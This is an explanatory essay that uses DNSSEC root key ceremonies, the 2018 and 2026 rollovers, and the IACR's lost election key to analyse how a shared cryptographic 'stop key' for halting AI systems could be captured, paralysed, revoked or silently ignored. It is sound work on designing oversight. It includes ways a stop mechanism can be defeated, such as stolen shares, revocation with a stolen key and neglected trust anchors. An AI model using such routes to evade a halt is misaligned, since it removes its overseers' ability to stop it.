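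The crypto officers then put their credentials into the HSM one at a time. Smartcards also need a PIN, but IANA publishes it (11223344) in its policy, so the protection comes from the locks around the cards and the people watching them.

With the HSM unlocked, the administrator plugs in a USB stick containing Verisign's request. The signing program checks that the holder of the current zone signing key made the request, then displays its dates and key numbers. It also computes a hash of the file and displays it as 32 words. In 2022 the first four were "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. Everyone else compares them with the words on the screen. If an attacker had swapped the file on its way to the ceremony, the words would not match.

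When they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. It produces one signature for each of the nine bundles and saves them to a USB stick. Staff shut down the HSM, seal the equipment and credentials in bags, and return them to the safes. IANA usually sends the signed file to Verisign the next day. Verisign checks it again and loads it into its system, which publishes each bundle at the right time without using the KSK again.

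All of this follows a script with numbered steps, and witnesses add their initials and the time as each step is completed. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August 2026 was scheduled for four hours in the afternoon, with the following day in reserve. The program ran four times because ICANN was about to replace the KSK and wanted alternative sets of signatures in case it had to delay or reverse the change. The four logs begin within 16 minutes of each other. Participants spent most of the afternoon getting the equipment out, checking it, putting it away and destroying two old HSMs.

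### What the "seven people who control the internet" can do

The key ceremony illustrated in a September 2026 article in *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) was broadcast live, and IANA has since published footage from three cameras. The article's headline nonetheless refers to a "covert process", and the article introduces the participants as a "secret group". Its tone echoes a popular story that seven people hold the keys to the internet and could switch it off, or restart it after a disaster.

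Three colluding crypto officers couldn't use their metal keys, because the deposit boxes are in a safe they can't open, inside a room they can't enter alone. Five recovery key share holders could rebuild the key that decrypts the backups, but the backups are also in a safe, so even all 21 representatives together would need the staff's help.

If enough staff and crypto officers conspired to use an HSM in secret, they could sign a zone signing key of their own and use it to sign a false root zone. Resolvers would accept the false zone, but only if the conspirators could get it to them, for instance by intercepting their traffic to the root servers. The conspirators could then give those resolvers a false address for any domain name. They still could not change the root zone on the real root servers, read people's messages or turn off the network. A browser would also check a website's certificate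 separately, although someone who controls a site's DNS answers may be able to obtain a certificate for it too.

The crypto officers don't edit the root zone file or decide what it contains. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to remove Russia's domains from the file, the request did not involve the holders of the KSK.

Crypto officers would have more effect by refusing to take part than by plotting together, though less than the story suggests. Each of the two sites has seven officers and needs three for a ceremony, so five must stay away to block one site and ten to block both. IANA's policy also requires emergency procedures for when too few representatives are available.

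If the crypto officers can neither seize the key nor withhold it for good, their value lies in making its use visible. IANA's policy calls "undetected" theft or use of the key completely unacceptable, and much of the ceremony serves to prevent it. The script is public, so outsiders can check it against the annotated copy and the video. IANA also publishes the laptop's operating system with its hash, so other experts can examine the software. A secret visit between ceremonies would show up in the door logs and camera recordings, and would probably leave broken bags. An independent accounting firm audits the whole operation every year.

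These measures depend on people noticing a problem and objecting. An open HSM signs whatever the laptop sends it, so staff have to enforce IANA's rule that the KSK may sign only the root's key set. Someone in the room has to recognise a wrong request in the few minutes before the administrator approves it. Comparing the spoken words helps, but it shows only that the file came from Verisign unaltered, so it would not catch a bad key that Verisign had put in the request.

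The representatives also have no say over the rules. The Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN staff, writes them, and changes take effect as soon as PTI publishes them. In an emergency, the operator may create a temporary KSK without the usual ceremony. If the old key were lost, resolvers would not automatically accept the temporary one, so the many companies and individuals who run resolvers would decide whether to accept it.

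### When nobody signs

The root's signatures expire, so its operators have to take the key out of the safe regularly to make new ones. Each ceremony produces nine signatures, which last 21 days each and start about ten days apart. In the last quarter of 2022, the first ran from 1 to 22 October, the second from 11 October to 1 November, and the ninth from 20 December to 10 January. If ICANN had failed to produce any signatures for 2023, validation would have begun to fail on 10 January.

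The damage would extend to names that don't use DNSSEC, because a resolver that checks signatures needs signed proof from a parent zone that a name is unsigned. Without a valid signature on the root's keys, the resolver could not trust anything below them and would return errors for nearly every name. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) warns of "total DNS resolution failures" on networks whose resolvers lack the current trust anchor. Expired root signatures would have the same effect on every validating resolver at about the same time. Resolvers that don't check signatures would keep working. Operators of validating resolvers could restore service by turning the checks off, but would lose the protection against forged answers.

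To guard against this, PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. The August 2026 ceremony took place 50 days before its signatures came into use. The next one, which IANA's page *DNSSEC Information* lists for 12 November, would also fall 50 days before the start of its quarter, on 1 January 2027.

The 33 days have to cover even the permanent loss of the key, which staff might not discover until they try to use it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) gives the operator 48 hours to publish a replacement and resolver operators at least 30 days after that to install it, which adds up to 32 days. The last of the old signatures provides about nine more days because it runs into the new quarter. The plan classes a shortage of crypto officers as only a medium-level incident, since the key would still exist and the operator would only have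 to find a way to use it.

The important difference for halt authority is that a system keeps running if nobody signs a stop order, whereas validation stops if nobody signs at the root, as it would for a machine whose permission had expired. The root's key holders also know months in advance when they have to act. Under IANA's policy, the organisation should be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, with a target of 48 hours in an emergency. These limits are sensible for the root, which has weeks of signatures prepared in advance, but they are far too slow for stopping an agent that is already doing harm.

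### Locks, lockdowns and ageing hardware

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff could not open one of the safes because its lock had failed. A locksmith had to drill into it, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. Its signatures were for the quarter beginning on 1 April, so the delay used up four days of a seven-week margin and resolvers were unaffected. The delay came from equipment that all the key holders depended on, not from a holder refusing or losing a key, so raising or lowering the threshold would have made no difference. The repair also showed that whoever controls the building can eventually break into a safe, though doing so leaves visible damage.

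The pandemic caused a more serious problem weeks later, because the crypto officers could no longer travel. On 7 April 2020 IANA changed its policy to allow signatures more than the usual 180 days into the future. On 23 April a small group of staff held a ceremony in El Segundo and signed for three quarters instead of one. Several crypto officers had sent in the metal keys to their deposit boxes beforehand and watched by video while staff used them.

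This kept the root running, but it weakened the division of power because, for this ceremony, ICANN's staff had the metal keys that normally prevent them from using the KSK alone. The officers could still watch and protest, but they couldn't keep a box shut by staying away. Normal in-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

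Signing further ahead is also risky because, if a thief stole one of Verisign's zone signing keys, a KSK signature made in advance would still authenticate that key on its scheduled dates. ICANN therefore had to withhold the extra signatures until they were within 180 days of expiring. The policy also requires both operators to consent and their executives to approve.

Hardware caused the next delay. In March 2023 the manufacturer of the Keyper HSMs announced that the model was nearing the end of its life. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, wrote in a message reposted in the forum thread *DNS security and key ceremonies* that his team would buy spares and look into putting new batteries in old units. On 27 April, ICANN generated a new KSK as planned, but the key would have stayed in use after the manufacturer stopped supporting the modules that held it. ICANN abandoned the key unused, switched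 to Thales and generated another on 26 April 2024.

ICANN had relied on a single supplier despite having two sites with seven officers at each. The change of hardware and the pandemic also kept the previous KSK in service longer than intended. PTI's practice statement schedules a replacement after at most five years of operation, but IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the key signed for eight years, from 11 October 2018 to 11 October 2026.

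Smaller problems are routine. *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, an IANA help page, mentions mistakes in the script, missed steps, absent staff and faulty equipment. The people in the room then agree on a plan before continuing. A crypto officer reports, in an account from LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years in the role to follow the script without exception. Four officers attended, one more than the HSM needed.

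## What the root key rollovers of 2018 and 2026 showed

A few people can create a new root key in an afternoon, but the key is useless until resolvers accept its signatures. Nobody has a full list of those resolvers, which internet providers, companies, universities and hobbyists run on anything from server farms to home routers. ICANN can't force these operators to install a new key. *Rolling the root key* (2026), by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, estimates that about 35% of internet users depend on resolvers that check signatures.

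ICANN has changed the root key twice, on 11 October 2018 and on 11 October 2026. People who shared a stop key would also have to replace it if someone stole it or its signature method became unsafe, because refreshing their shares would not change the key.

Nobody is known to have stolen the root key before either rollover. APNIC gives two reasons for replacing such a key anyway. Long use gives an attacker more time to break it, and regular changes keep the people who run it in practice. *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Champika, 2026) gives a third reason, that "planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement".

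### How a resolver learns to trust a new key

Wessels and Arends list three ways for a new trust anchor to reach a resolver. An administrator can install it by hand, the maker of the operating system can include it in an update, or the resolver can pick it up automatically under RFC 5011, an internet protocol written for this purpose. They expected most resolvers to use the automatic method.

Under RFC 5011, resolvers use the old key to authenticate the new one. ICANN adds the new key to the root's published key set and signs the whole set with the old key. When a resolver finds the new key, it checks the old key's signature, marks the new key as a candidate and starts a 30-day timer. If a correctly signed set arrives without the new key in that time, the resolver drops the candidate and has to start again. If the key is still there after 30 days, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors.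 ICANN can then start signing with the new key. Some months later it marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers delete it.

The 30-day wait protects against a thief who steals the old key. He could use it to sign a key set that includes a key of his own, and if resolvers accepted new keys at once, his key would still work after ICANN replaced the stolen one. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that, because of the wait, he would have to keep control for over a month before resolvers trusted his key. During that month, he would also have to stop the genuine key set from reaching any resolver he wanted to fool. But the wait doesn't stop him from forging answers with the stolen key on the first day.

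The protocol works only on a resolver that is running, connected and able to save its state. Some resolvers lack permission to write the new key to disk. Others lose their stored state when an operator updates the software or moves it to another machine, a risk that the Czech site Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* (2026) points out. A router that spent 2025 and most of 2026 in a warehouse with only the old key stored can't get the new key by this method, because the old key no longer signs anything the router could check.

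The protocol also cannot help if ICANN loses the only key that resolvers trust. Operators would then have to install the replacement by hand or through a software update.

### Asking resolvers what they trust

Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 adopt a new root key without notifying ICANN, and until 2017 the root's operators had no standard way to find out how many had done so. RFC 8145, published that April, specifies how resolvers report which keys they trust. Each key has a short identifying number, which is 20326 for the key that ICANN introduced in 2017 and 38696 for the one it introduced in 2025. A resolver that trusts both queries the root servers for the made-up name "_ta-4f66-9728", which contains those two numbers in hexadecimal. The root servers' operators can then count the reports in their logs.

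The count leaves out every resolver whose software doesn't send reports. Several resolvers can share one internet address, or pass their queries through another resolver, so reports from one address may seem to conflict from day to day. The reports also don't show how many people use each resolver. APNIC's author points out that some serve millions, while the one on his laptop serves only him. The reports are unsigned, so anyone can send a false one.

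A later method, RFC 8509, tests resolvers from the user's side instead. A test page tries to load something from an address beginning "root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696". A resolver that supports the test answers normally if it trusts key 38696 and returns an error if it doesn't. A second address, with "not-ta" in place of "is-ta", produces the opposite results. APNIC puts these addresses in online advertisements, which reach a sample of ordinary users every day. However, devices see the same error when a resolver has failed, and many react by trying a different resolver, whose answer then hides the first one's.

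### The decision to postpone in 2017

The first change was also the first use of RFC 5011 on the live root. ICANN began planning it in December 2014, published a plan in March 2016 and put the new key into the root zone on 11 July 2017. The key was due to start signing on 11 October.

The Verisign engineer who had started work on RFC 8145 writes on CircleID (2017) that he had expected its reporting method to arrive too late for this change, but the makers of BIND, a widely used resolver program, had added an early version in mid-2016. In May 2017 he began counting reports at the two root servers Verisign runs. On 10 August, exactly 30 days after ICANN published the new key, the number of sources that trusted only the old one fell sharply, which was good evidence that RFC 5011 worked for many resolvers.

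But between 6% and 8% of the reporting sources kept listing only the old key through the rest of August and September. Verisign gave ICANN the figure in late August. On 27 September, two weeks before the scheduled change, ICANN postponed it.

In hindsight, the figure could have been too high or too low, though the engineer called it a "known lower-bound" on the possible breakage. Wessels and Arends write that some sources reported keys that the root had never used, and that others sometimes reported the new key and sometimes only the old one. Many of the sources that seemed unready may therefore have been ready. But only fairly new software sent reports, so the count missed older resolvers, which were probably less well maintained.

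Because the evidence was so poor, it mattered most that a delay would do little harm. ICANN had no urgent reason to replace the old key, and the plan allowed it to keep signing with that key for another quarter. The choice would have been much harder if someone had stolen the old key, since every extra quarter would have given the thief three more months to use it.

During the delay, ICANN and Verisign analysed the reports and contacted software developers whose code lacked the new key and operators who didn't seem to have adopted it. The reports improved, but they still couldn't show how many users were at risk. In August 2018 ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee found no reason to delay again, but a minority of its members dissented because they thought going ahead was riskier than waiting for newer measurement methods to show who would be affected. ICANN's board approved the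 change in September.

### October 2018

ICANN switched to the new key at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018. The effects took two days to appear in full, because resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key set for 48 hours before fetching it again. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) describes measurements from a worldwide network of small probes, in which the new signature gradually replaced the old one over those 48 hours.

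The 2018 rollover caused far less breakage than expected from the 2017 figures. Four days after the switch, ICANN reported that no significant number of users seemed to have suffered lasting harm, and that the damage had come nowhere near the level at which it would have reversed the change. More than two weeks after the switch, ICANN (2018) knew of only a handful of affected resolvers, and as far as it could tell, all of them had recovered. Two internet providers also had outages around the time of the switch, but ICANN had not yet established whether the new key had caused them.

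The extra year may have prevented the damage, or the reports may have exaggerated the danger from the start. Both are probably partly true, but the published results can't show how much each mattered. ICANN's count is also probably low, because an operator who fixes a fault in ten minutes or turns off signature checking has little reason to report it. APNIC Labs tried to avoid this problem by using advertisements to test about five million users a day and counting how many were behind resolvers that checked signatures. A fall in that number after the switch would have shown that operators were turning the checks off.

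Retiring the old key caused an unexpected problem. After ICANN marked it as revoked on 11 January 2019, some resolvers repeatedly requested the root's key set, causing a surge of traffic to the root servers. The surge ended when ICANN removed the revoked key from the zone that March. The root servers handled the load, but the episode showed that faulty receivers can also put a load on the system that issues the keys.

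Some resolvers never stopped trusting the old key. According to Verisign, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the 2010 key in March 2025, and about 3.5% did in July 2026. APNIC suspects that operating system updates still contain it. Anyone with a copy of that key could still try to deceive those resolvers seven years after its revocation.

### October 2026

For the second rollover, ICANN published the new key, KSK-2024, in the root zone 21 months before signing anything with it. The original plan for 2017 allowed only three months.

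| Step | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| New key appears in the root zone | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers can start to trust it | 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| New key starts signing | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| ICANN revokes the old key | 11 January 2019 | 11 January 2027 (planned) |

Wessels and Arends found that the share of resolvers reporting that they trusted the new key rose steeply once the 30 days were over, closely matching the curve from the first change. After about 500 days, the share was above 95% in both cases.

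APNIC's advertisements gave a very different result. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers showed clear signs that those resolvers trusted the new key. APNIC then added the "not-ta" question for the new key to filter out false results. The share with a clear yes fell from 17% to 12%, while 7% now gave a clear no. The rest gave contradictory answers or used resolvers that didn't support the test. The extra question also seems to have made more users drop out partway. APNIC concluded that it didn't know whether resolvers in general had learned the new key.

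The October rollover provided a rough check on those numbers. If 7% of users behind signature-checking resolvers had lacked the new key, about 2.5% of all internet users would have lost access to most domain names within two days. Nobody reported an outage on that scale, so most of the 7% must have been measurement error.

The new key started signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. On Monday morning, 12 October, *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, found that Google's public resolver was still serving a stored copy of the key set with the old signature. By Tuesday morning, no one on the main mailing list for DNS operators had reported trouble from the change.

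A few reports turned up elsewhere. Domain Brief found a post by an administrator of Zimbra, an email program for organisations. The administrator said that servers running version 22.04 or older of the Ubuntu operating system had been unable to find signed domains since the Sunday, which left emails stuck in the queue.

The best-documented failure involved a home router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, describes how Reddit's main page loaded on 12 October but its images did not. His year-old ASUS router had the latest firmware, released on 31 August, and checked signatures but trusted only the old key. The images came from separate addresses that the router rejected, while Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers found all of them. When he set the router to skip the signature check for those addresses, they worked.

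The router uses dnsmasq, a program that doesn't follow RFC 5011. Its maintainer expects whoever distributes the software to supply new keys in updates, and ASUS had not done so for this model. Volunteers who make alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the key in February. Niiranen, who used AI tools for his tests and write-up, doesn't claim that every ASUS router was affected. The signature check seems to be off by default, and he found no reliable count of affected customers. The owner of another ASUS model reported the same fault, even with firmware dated 7 October.

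On 15 October ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, but said it had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. As in 2018, the evidence supports the claim that no large provider failed. The evidence is much weaker for small providers, whose users see a page that won't load and have no reason to suspect the root key change.

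### The planned move to ECDSA

Both rollovers replaced one RSA key with another, so resolvers needed a new key but no new software for checking signatures. ICANN wants the next key to use a different method, ECDSA, whose signatures are 64 bytes instead of 256. It asked for public comments between February and April 2026, and the 12 submissions ranged from broad support to technical concerns, according to its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Domain Brief reports that ICANN will go ahead with the proposal unchanged, create the ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

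That would be quicker than the eight years that each of the first two keys served, and close to ICANN's aim of three years, given in its slides for DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. The ECDSA key may not last long either, since ECDSA is no safer from quantum computers than RSA. If ICANN keeps to NIST's 2035 target for ending the use of both kinds of signature, the root will need another method about six years after the RSA key retires, and resolvers will need new software to check it.

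### When the signatures are wrong: .de and .al

Two failures one level below the root show how resolver operators respond when a signature check blocks their users. On 5 May 2026, faulty software at DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, produced invalid signatures. No attacker was involved, but resolvers can't distinguish a broken signature from a forged one, so those that checked the signatures refused to give out the addresses, as they are supposed to.

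Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) describes how a botched key change made Albania's .al domain fail on 3 July. At about 14:15 UTC the domain's operator published a new key and withdrew the old one, while the root zone still listed the old key's fingerprint. As their stored copies expired, resolvers that checked signatures could no longer reach any .al name, including those of banks and government services. At about 17:00 the operator removed the new key without restoring the old one. Names worked again from about 19:15, after the operator had the old key's fingerprint removed from the root zone, but this left the whole domain without signatures.

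Cloudflare set its public resolver, 1.1.1.1, to treat .de and later .al as unsigned, without waiting for either registry to finish its repairs. This made the names resolve again, in the case of .al two hours before the operator's own fix. It also removed the protection against forged answers. Responses didn't show this during the .de failure, but for .al Cloudflare added a code to each one indicating that it had skipped the signature check.

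The Albanian operator could end its crisis in five hours because the root zone sits above .al and could drop the outdated fingerprint for everyone at once. No zone sits above the root, so if ICANN made the same mistake, it would have to restore the old signatures. It could do that only if it still had the old key.

### Replacing the key behind a stop order

The two root key rollovers suggest that a machine can fail to obey a stop order signed with a shared key even if every keyholder does their job. ICANN's staff and the crypto officers made no known mistake in October 2026, but Niiranen's router still rejected valid answers because its manufacturer had not shipped an update. Similarly, a machine with an outdated trust anchor would reject a genuine stop order, however many keyholders had signed it.

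This fault would be harder to notice with a stop key than with the root key. A resolver without the new root key stops finding names within two days, and its users complain, but a machine without the new stop key keeps working as before, and its operator may not find out until someone tries to stop it. The people in charge of the key would have to check for the fault, for instance by sending every machine a harmless signed test message and following up on those that don't respond correctly.

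They might find this easier than ICANN did, because few data centres run large AI models compared with the number of resolvers, and a regulator could require each one to register. But the root key rollover showed the risk of relying on a single figure for readiness. In the spring and summer of 2026, over 95% of resolvers appeared ready by one method, while another could confirm readiness for only 12% of users. Neither method could identify the machines that would fail.

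The slow replacement of keys is a more serious problem. Suppose thieves copy enough shares to sign false stop orders. If machines follow RFC 5011 and trust only the stolen key, they need at least 30 days to accept a new one, and the thieves can keep shutting systems down in the meantime. Shortening the wait to a day would help the rightful holders recover, but it would help the thieves just as much, because they could use the stolen key to introduce their own.

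Revocation is faster, since RFC 5011 requires a resolver to drop a key as soon as it receives a revocation signed with that key. The holders could end the false orders this way, but if the machines trusted no other key, nobody could then order them to stop. A thief who wanted to keep a dangerous system running could cause the same result deliberately by signing a revocation with the stolen key.

A spare key solves much of this. From February 2025 until October 2026, most resolvers trusted both the old root key and the new one, so ICANN could have brought the switch forward if the old key had been compromised. Once ICANN revokes the old key, as planned for January 2027, it will have no spare until it publishes the next one. The holders of halt authority could install two trust anchors from the start and use the second only to replace the first. ICANN keeps both keys at the same two sites,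 so a break-in there might expose them together. A spare stop key would be safer at another site with different guards.

The root key rollovers are a poor guide to how willingly machines' owners would cooperate with a change of stop key. ICANN announced both rollovers long in advance and could postpone the first by a year, while a stolen stop key would leave no time for notice or delay. Resolver operators also want a rollover to succeed, because their customers lose service if it fails. A company whose AI agents earn money has no such incentive to install a new stop key promptly, at least until a stop order comes. It could also pass off deliberate neglect as an oversight, which would be easy to believe after ASUS failed to update its own router. Even operators acting in good faith may switch off a check that hurts their customers, as Cloudflare did twice in 2026.

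## How many holders must agree

A group that shares a stop key has to choose how many holders must sign. The cryptography works with any threshold, so the choice depends on how likely the holders are to be bribed, asleep or mistaken, and how much harm would follow in each case. Nobody has measured these risks for a real stop key, but even rough guesses rule out most thresholds.

### Seven holders and one stop order

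Suppose seven bodies share a stop key. Each has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control over a year. In an emergency, each has a 20% chance of being unreachable in time. Suppose also that these risks are independent from one holder to the next.

With a threshold of three, capture takes at least three compromised holders. The chance that three particular holders are compromised and the other four are not is 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 1 in 9,800. There are 35 ways to pick three holders out of seven, which brings the chance to 0.36%. Adding the much smaller chances of exactly four, five, six and seven compromised holders gives 0.38%. For any threshold k, with C(7, j) as the number of ways to pick j holders out of seven, the sum is:

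chance of capture = Σ C(7, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁷⁻ʲ, for j from k to 7

Paralysis takes at least 8 − k unreachable holders, since fewer than k are then left to sign:

chance of paralysis = Σ C(7, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁷⁻ʲ, for j from 8 − k to 7

The second sum is too optimistic because a compromised holder can refuse to sign a rightful order as well as sign a wrongful one. A holder helps only if it is both honest and reachable, and the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. The last column below uses 0.24 instead of 0.2 and 0.76 instead of 0.8.

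| Signatures needed | Capture | Paralysis | Paralysis if compromised holders also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 14.8% | 22% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 of 7 | almost nil | 79% | 85% |

High thresholds look worse here than they do in most discussions of security. Requiring five signatures instead of four makes capture, already very unlikely, 32 times less likely, but it raises the chance of paralysis by 11 or 12 percentage points. If one real emergency arises each year, the fifth signature is worth requiring only if a captured key would do more than about 600 times the harm of a missed stop. The fourth is worth requiring if it would do more than about eight times the harm. A group that puts the ratio between 8 and 600 should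 therefore choose four.

Compared with four of seven, the earlier example of nine holders with a threshold of five lowers the chance of capture from 0.019% to 0.003% and the chance of paralysis from 3.3% to 2.0%. In principle, a group could keep adding holders indefinitely. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, which shows that unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

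### The election that nobody could count

In November 2025, cryptographers at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) experienced the drawback of requiring every holder to agree. The IACR's election notice (2025) lists seven posts, three directors and four officers, to be filled using an online voting system called Helios. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025), which relays a BBC report.

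The Helios voting system adds up ballots while they are still encrypted, so only the total has to be decrypted. The IACR had three trustees, each with a private key, and decryption needed all three keys. In a statement quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), the association explained that this rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to fix the result or read individual votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key. Although the other two still had theirs, the votes could not be decrypted, and the association had to cancel the election.

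A new election began at once and was due to end on 20 December, according to CyberMaterial's *Cryptographers void election after key loss*. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, took his place. The association lowered the threshold to two of three and, according to heise online's *WTF*, introduced a set procedure for looking after the keys.

The original choice wasn't entirely deliberate. Helios itself had no k-of-n option, although other developers had added one to their own versions, according to speakers on *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers" (reported in Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*).

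If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails about 3% of the time and a two-of-three rule only 0.03% of the time. But the new two-of-three rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. If each trustee has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the risk that enough of them are dishonest to collude rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%. A reader commenting on Schneier's post suggested three of five instead. On the same assumptions, the risk of collusion would be 0.1% and the risk of losing too many keys 0.001%, both lower than under two of three. Two trustees still couldn't act alone, but the association would have had to find two more people.

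The association could hold its vote again, but a group that fails to stop a dangerous system has no such second chance. A lost stop key could also go unnoticed for much longer. Yung's loss came to light within days because the association needed his key as soon as voting closed, and the crypto officers of the DNS root use their credentials every few months. A stop key might go unused for years. Suppose each of the seven holders has a 3% chance per year of losing its share without noticing, and nobody checks for five years. Each share then has a 14% chance of being lost, and the chance of paralysis at four of seven rises from 3.3% to about 14%. A regular drill in which every holder signs a harmless message would bring that chance back down, with far less effort than recruiting more holders.

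### Waiting for the next signature

The 20% chance that a holder is unreachable depends on how long the group can wait. Suppose each holder takes 30 minutes on average to see the request, look at the evidence and sign, with times following an exponential distribution. Many replies then come quickly, a few take hours, and someone who hasn't answered after an hour will still take another 30 minutes on average.

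With seven people yet to reply, the first signature takes 30/7 minutes on average, or just over four. Six people are then left, so the second takes another 30/6, or five minutes, and the third another 30/5, or six. In general:

average wait for k signatures = 30 × (1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/(8 − k)) minutes

The third signature arrives after about 15 minutes on average, the fourth after 23, the fifth after 33 and the sixth after 48. The seventh arrives after 78, because only one holder is left to sign and that person needs another 30 minutes on average.

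In an emergency, the bad cases matter more than the average. Under these assumptions, a holder has a 20% chance of not having replied after 48 minutes, so the paralysis figures above apply to a group that has 48 minutes to act. If the group has only ten minutes, a three-of-seven rule fails 68% of the time and a four-of-seven rule 89% of the time. If it has two hours, a five-of-seven rule fails about once in 5,000 emergencies, but a seven-of-seven rule still fails 12% of the time.

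Faster replies help more than a lower threshold. If the holders are on call and answer in five minutes on average instead of half an hour, all the waits shrink to a sixth, and five signatures arrive in under six minutes. That is much sooner than three signatures from the slower holders. FROST takes a little longer because the same holders have to take part in both of its rounds.

The order in which people hear about the problem also matters. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees, whose members all examine a proposal at once, with hierarchies, in which each level examines it only after the level below has approved. A hierarchy saves work because higher levels don't have to examine proposals that a lower level has refused, but it causes the longest delays. Three holders who respond one after another, taking 30 minutes each, need 90 minutes on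 average, six times as long as the first three to respond out of seven people asked at once. A stop order that an official's superiors must approve in turn is a hierarchy of this kind, even if the last step is a k-of-n signature.

### Honest mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that every honest holder recognises a real emergency and votes to stop. In practice, holders will often be unsure, as outsiders still are about the order that stopped Fable 5. The threshold then also serves to combine several fallible judgements into one decision.

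Suppose each holder votes to halt in 80% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms, and that one alarm in a hundred is real. Before anyone votes, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. Each vote to halt multiplies those odds by 8, because such a vote is eight times as likely in a real danger as in a false alarm. Each vote against halting multiplies them by 2/9, because it has a 20% chance in a real danger and a 90% chance in a false alarm.

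If four holders vote to halt and three vote against, the odds of real danger rise by a factor of 8⁴ × (2/9)³, or about 45. They are now 45 to 99, which is a 31% chance. The alarm is still probably false, even though a majority voted to halt, because false alarms were much more common to begin with.

Halting may be right all the same, since the two mistakes don't cost the same. The expected harm of carrying on is the chance of danger times the cost of a missed halt. The expected harm of halting is the chance of a false alarm times the cost of a needless one. The group should halt when the first is larger, which gives the rule:

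prior odds × effect of the votes × (cost of a missed halt ÷ cost of a false halt) > 1

With five votes in favour, halting is right even if a missed halt is only a sixteenth as bad as a false one. With four votes, a missed halt must be more than 2.2 times as bad for halting to be right. The threshold rises to 79 times with three votes and about 2,850 times with two.

The table applies each threshold to 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are real. The last three columns give a weighted total of both kinds of mistake, in which each false halt counts as 1.

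| Signatures needed | Dangers missed | False halts | Total cost if a missed halt costs 1,000 | … costs 10 | … costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.04 | 1,482 | 1,519 | 1,482 | 1,482 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5 | 254 | 722 | 259 | 255 |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3 | 27 | 3,361 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 of 7 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 14,805 | 150 | 17 |
| 6 of 7 | 42.3 | 0.06 | 42,328 | 423 | 42 |

The best threshold is three when a missed halt is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, four when it is ten times as harmful, and five when the two are equally harmful. The threshold changes so little because turning one vote from "no" to "yes" multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 36. People who disagree tenfold about the harm of a shutdown, or about how rare real dangers are, will therefore choose thresholds that differ by at most one.

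A machine that counts signatures can't distinguish a holder who refused from one who couldn't be reached. If each holder is unreachable 20% of the time, a missing signature is weaker evidence against the halt, and the best thresholds drop to two, three and four. But with a threshold of two out of seven, an attacker has a 4.4% chance per year of controlling enough holders to shut the system down at will. A group that fears missed halts most might do better to keep the threshold at three and spend money on making holders easier to reach.

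### What economists found about committees

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the same problem in companies that must accept or reject investment projects. A justified stop order corresponds to a good project, and a needless one to a bad project. They use the binomial sum from the capture calculation to calculate how often a committee accepts each kind. They show that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and when a randomly chosen project would break even on average. If the projects on offer get worse, the committee should require more votes. Similarly, a group that receives mostly false alarms should set a higher threshold for stop orders than one whose alarms have already been well screened.

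They also show that when a committee grows, the best threshold rises by less than the number of new members, and by about half that number if members are equally prone to both mistakes. Under the same condition, the best threshold moves closer to a simple majority as members become more skilled. If all seven holders voted to halt in 95% of real dangers and 5% of false alarms, the best thresholds for the three cost ratios would be four, four and five.

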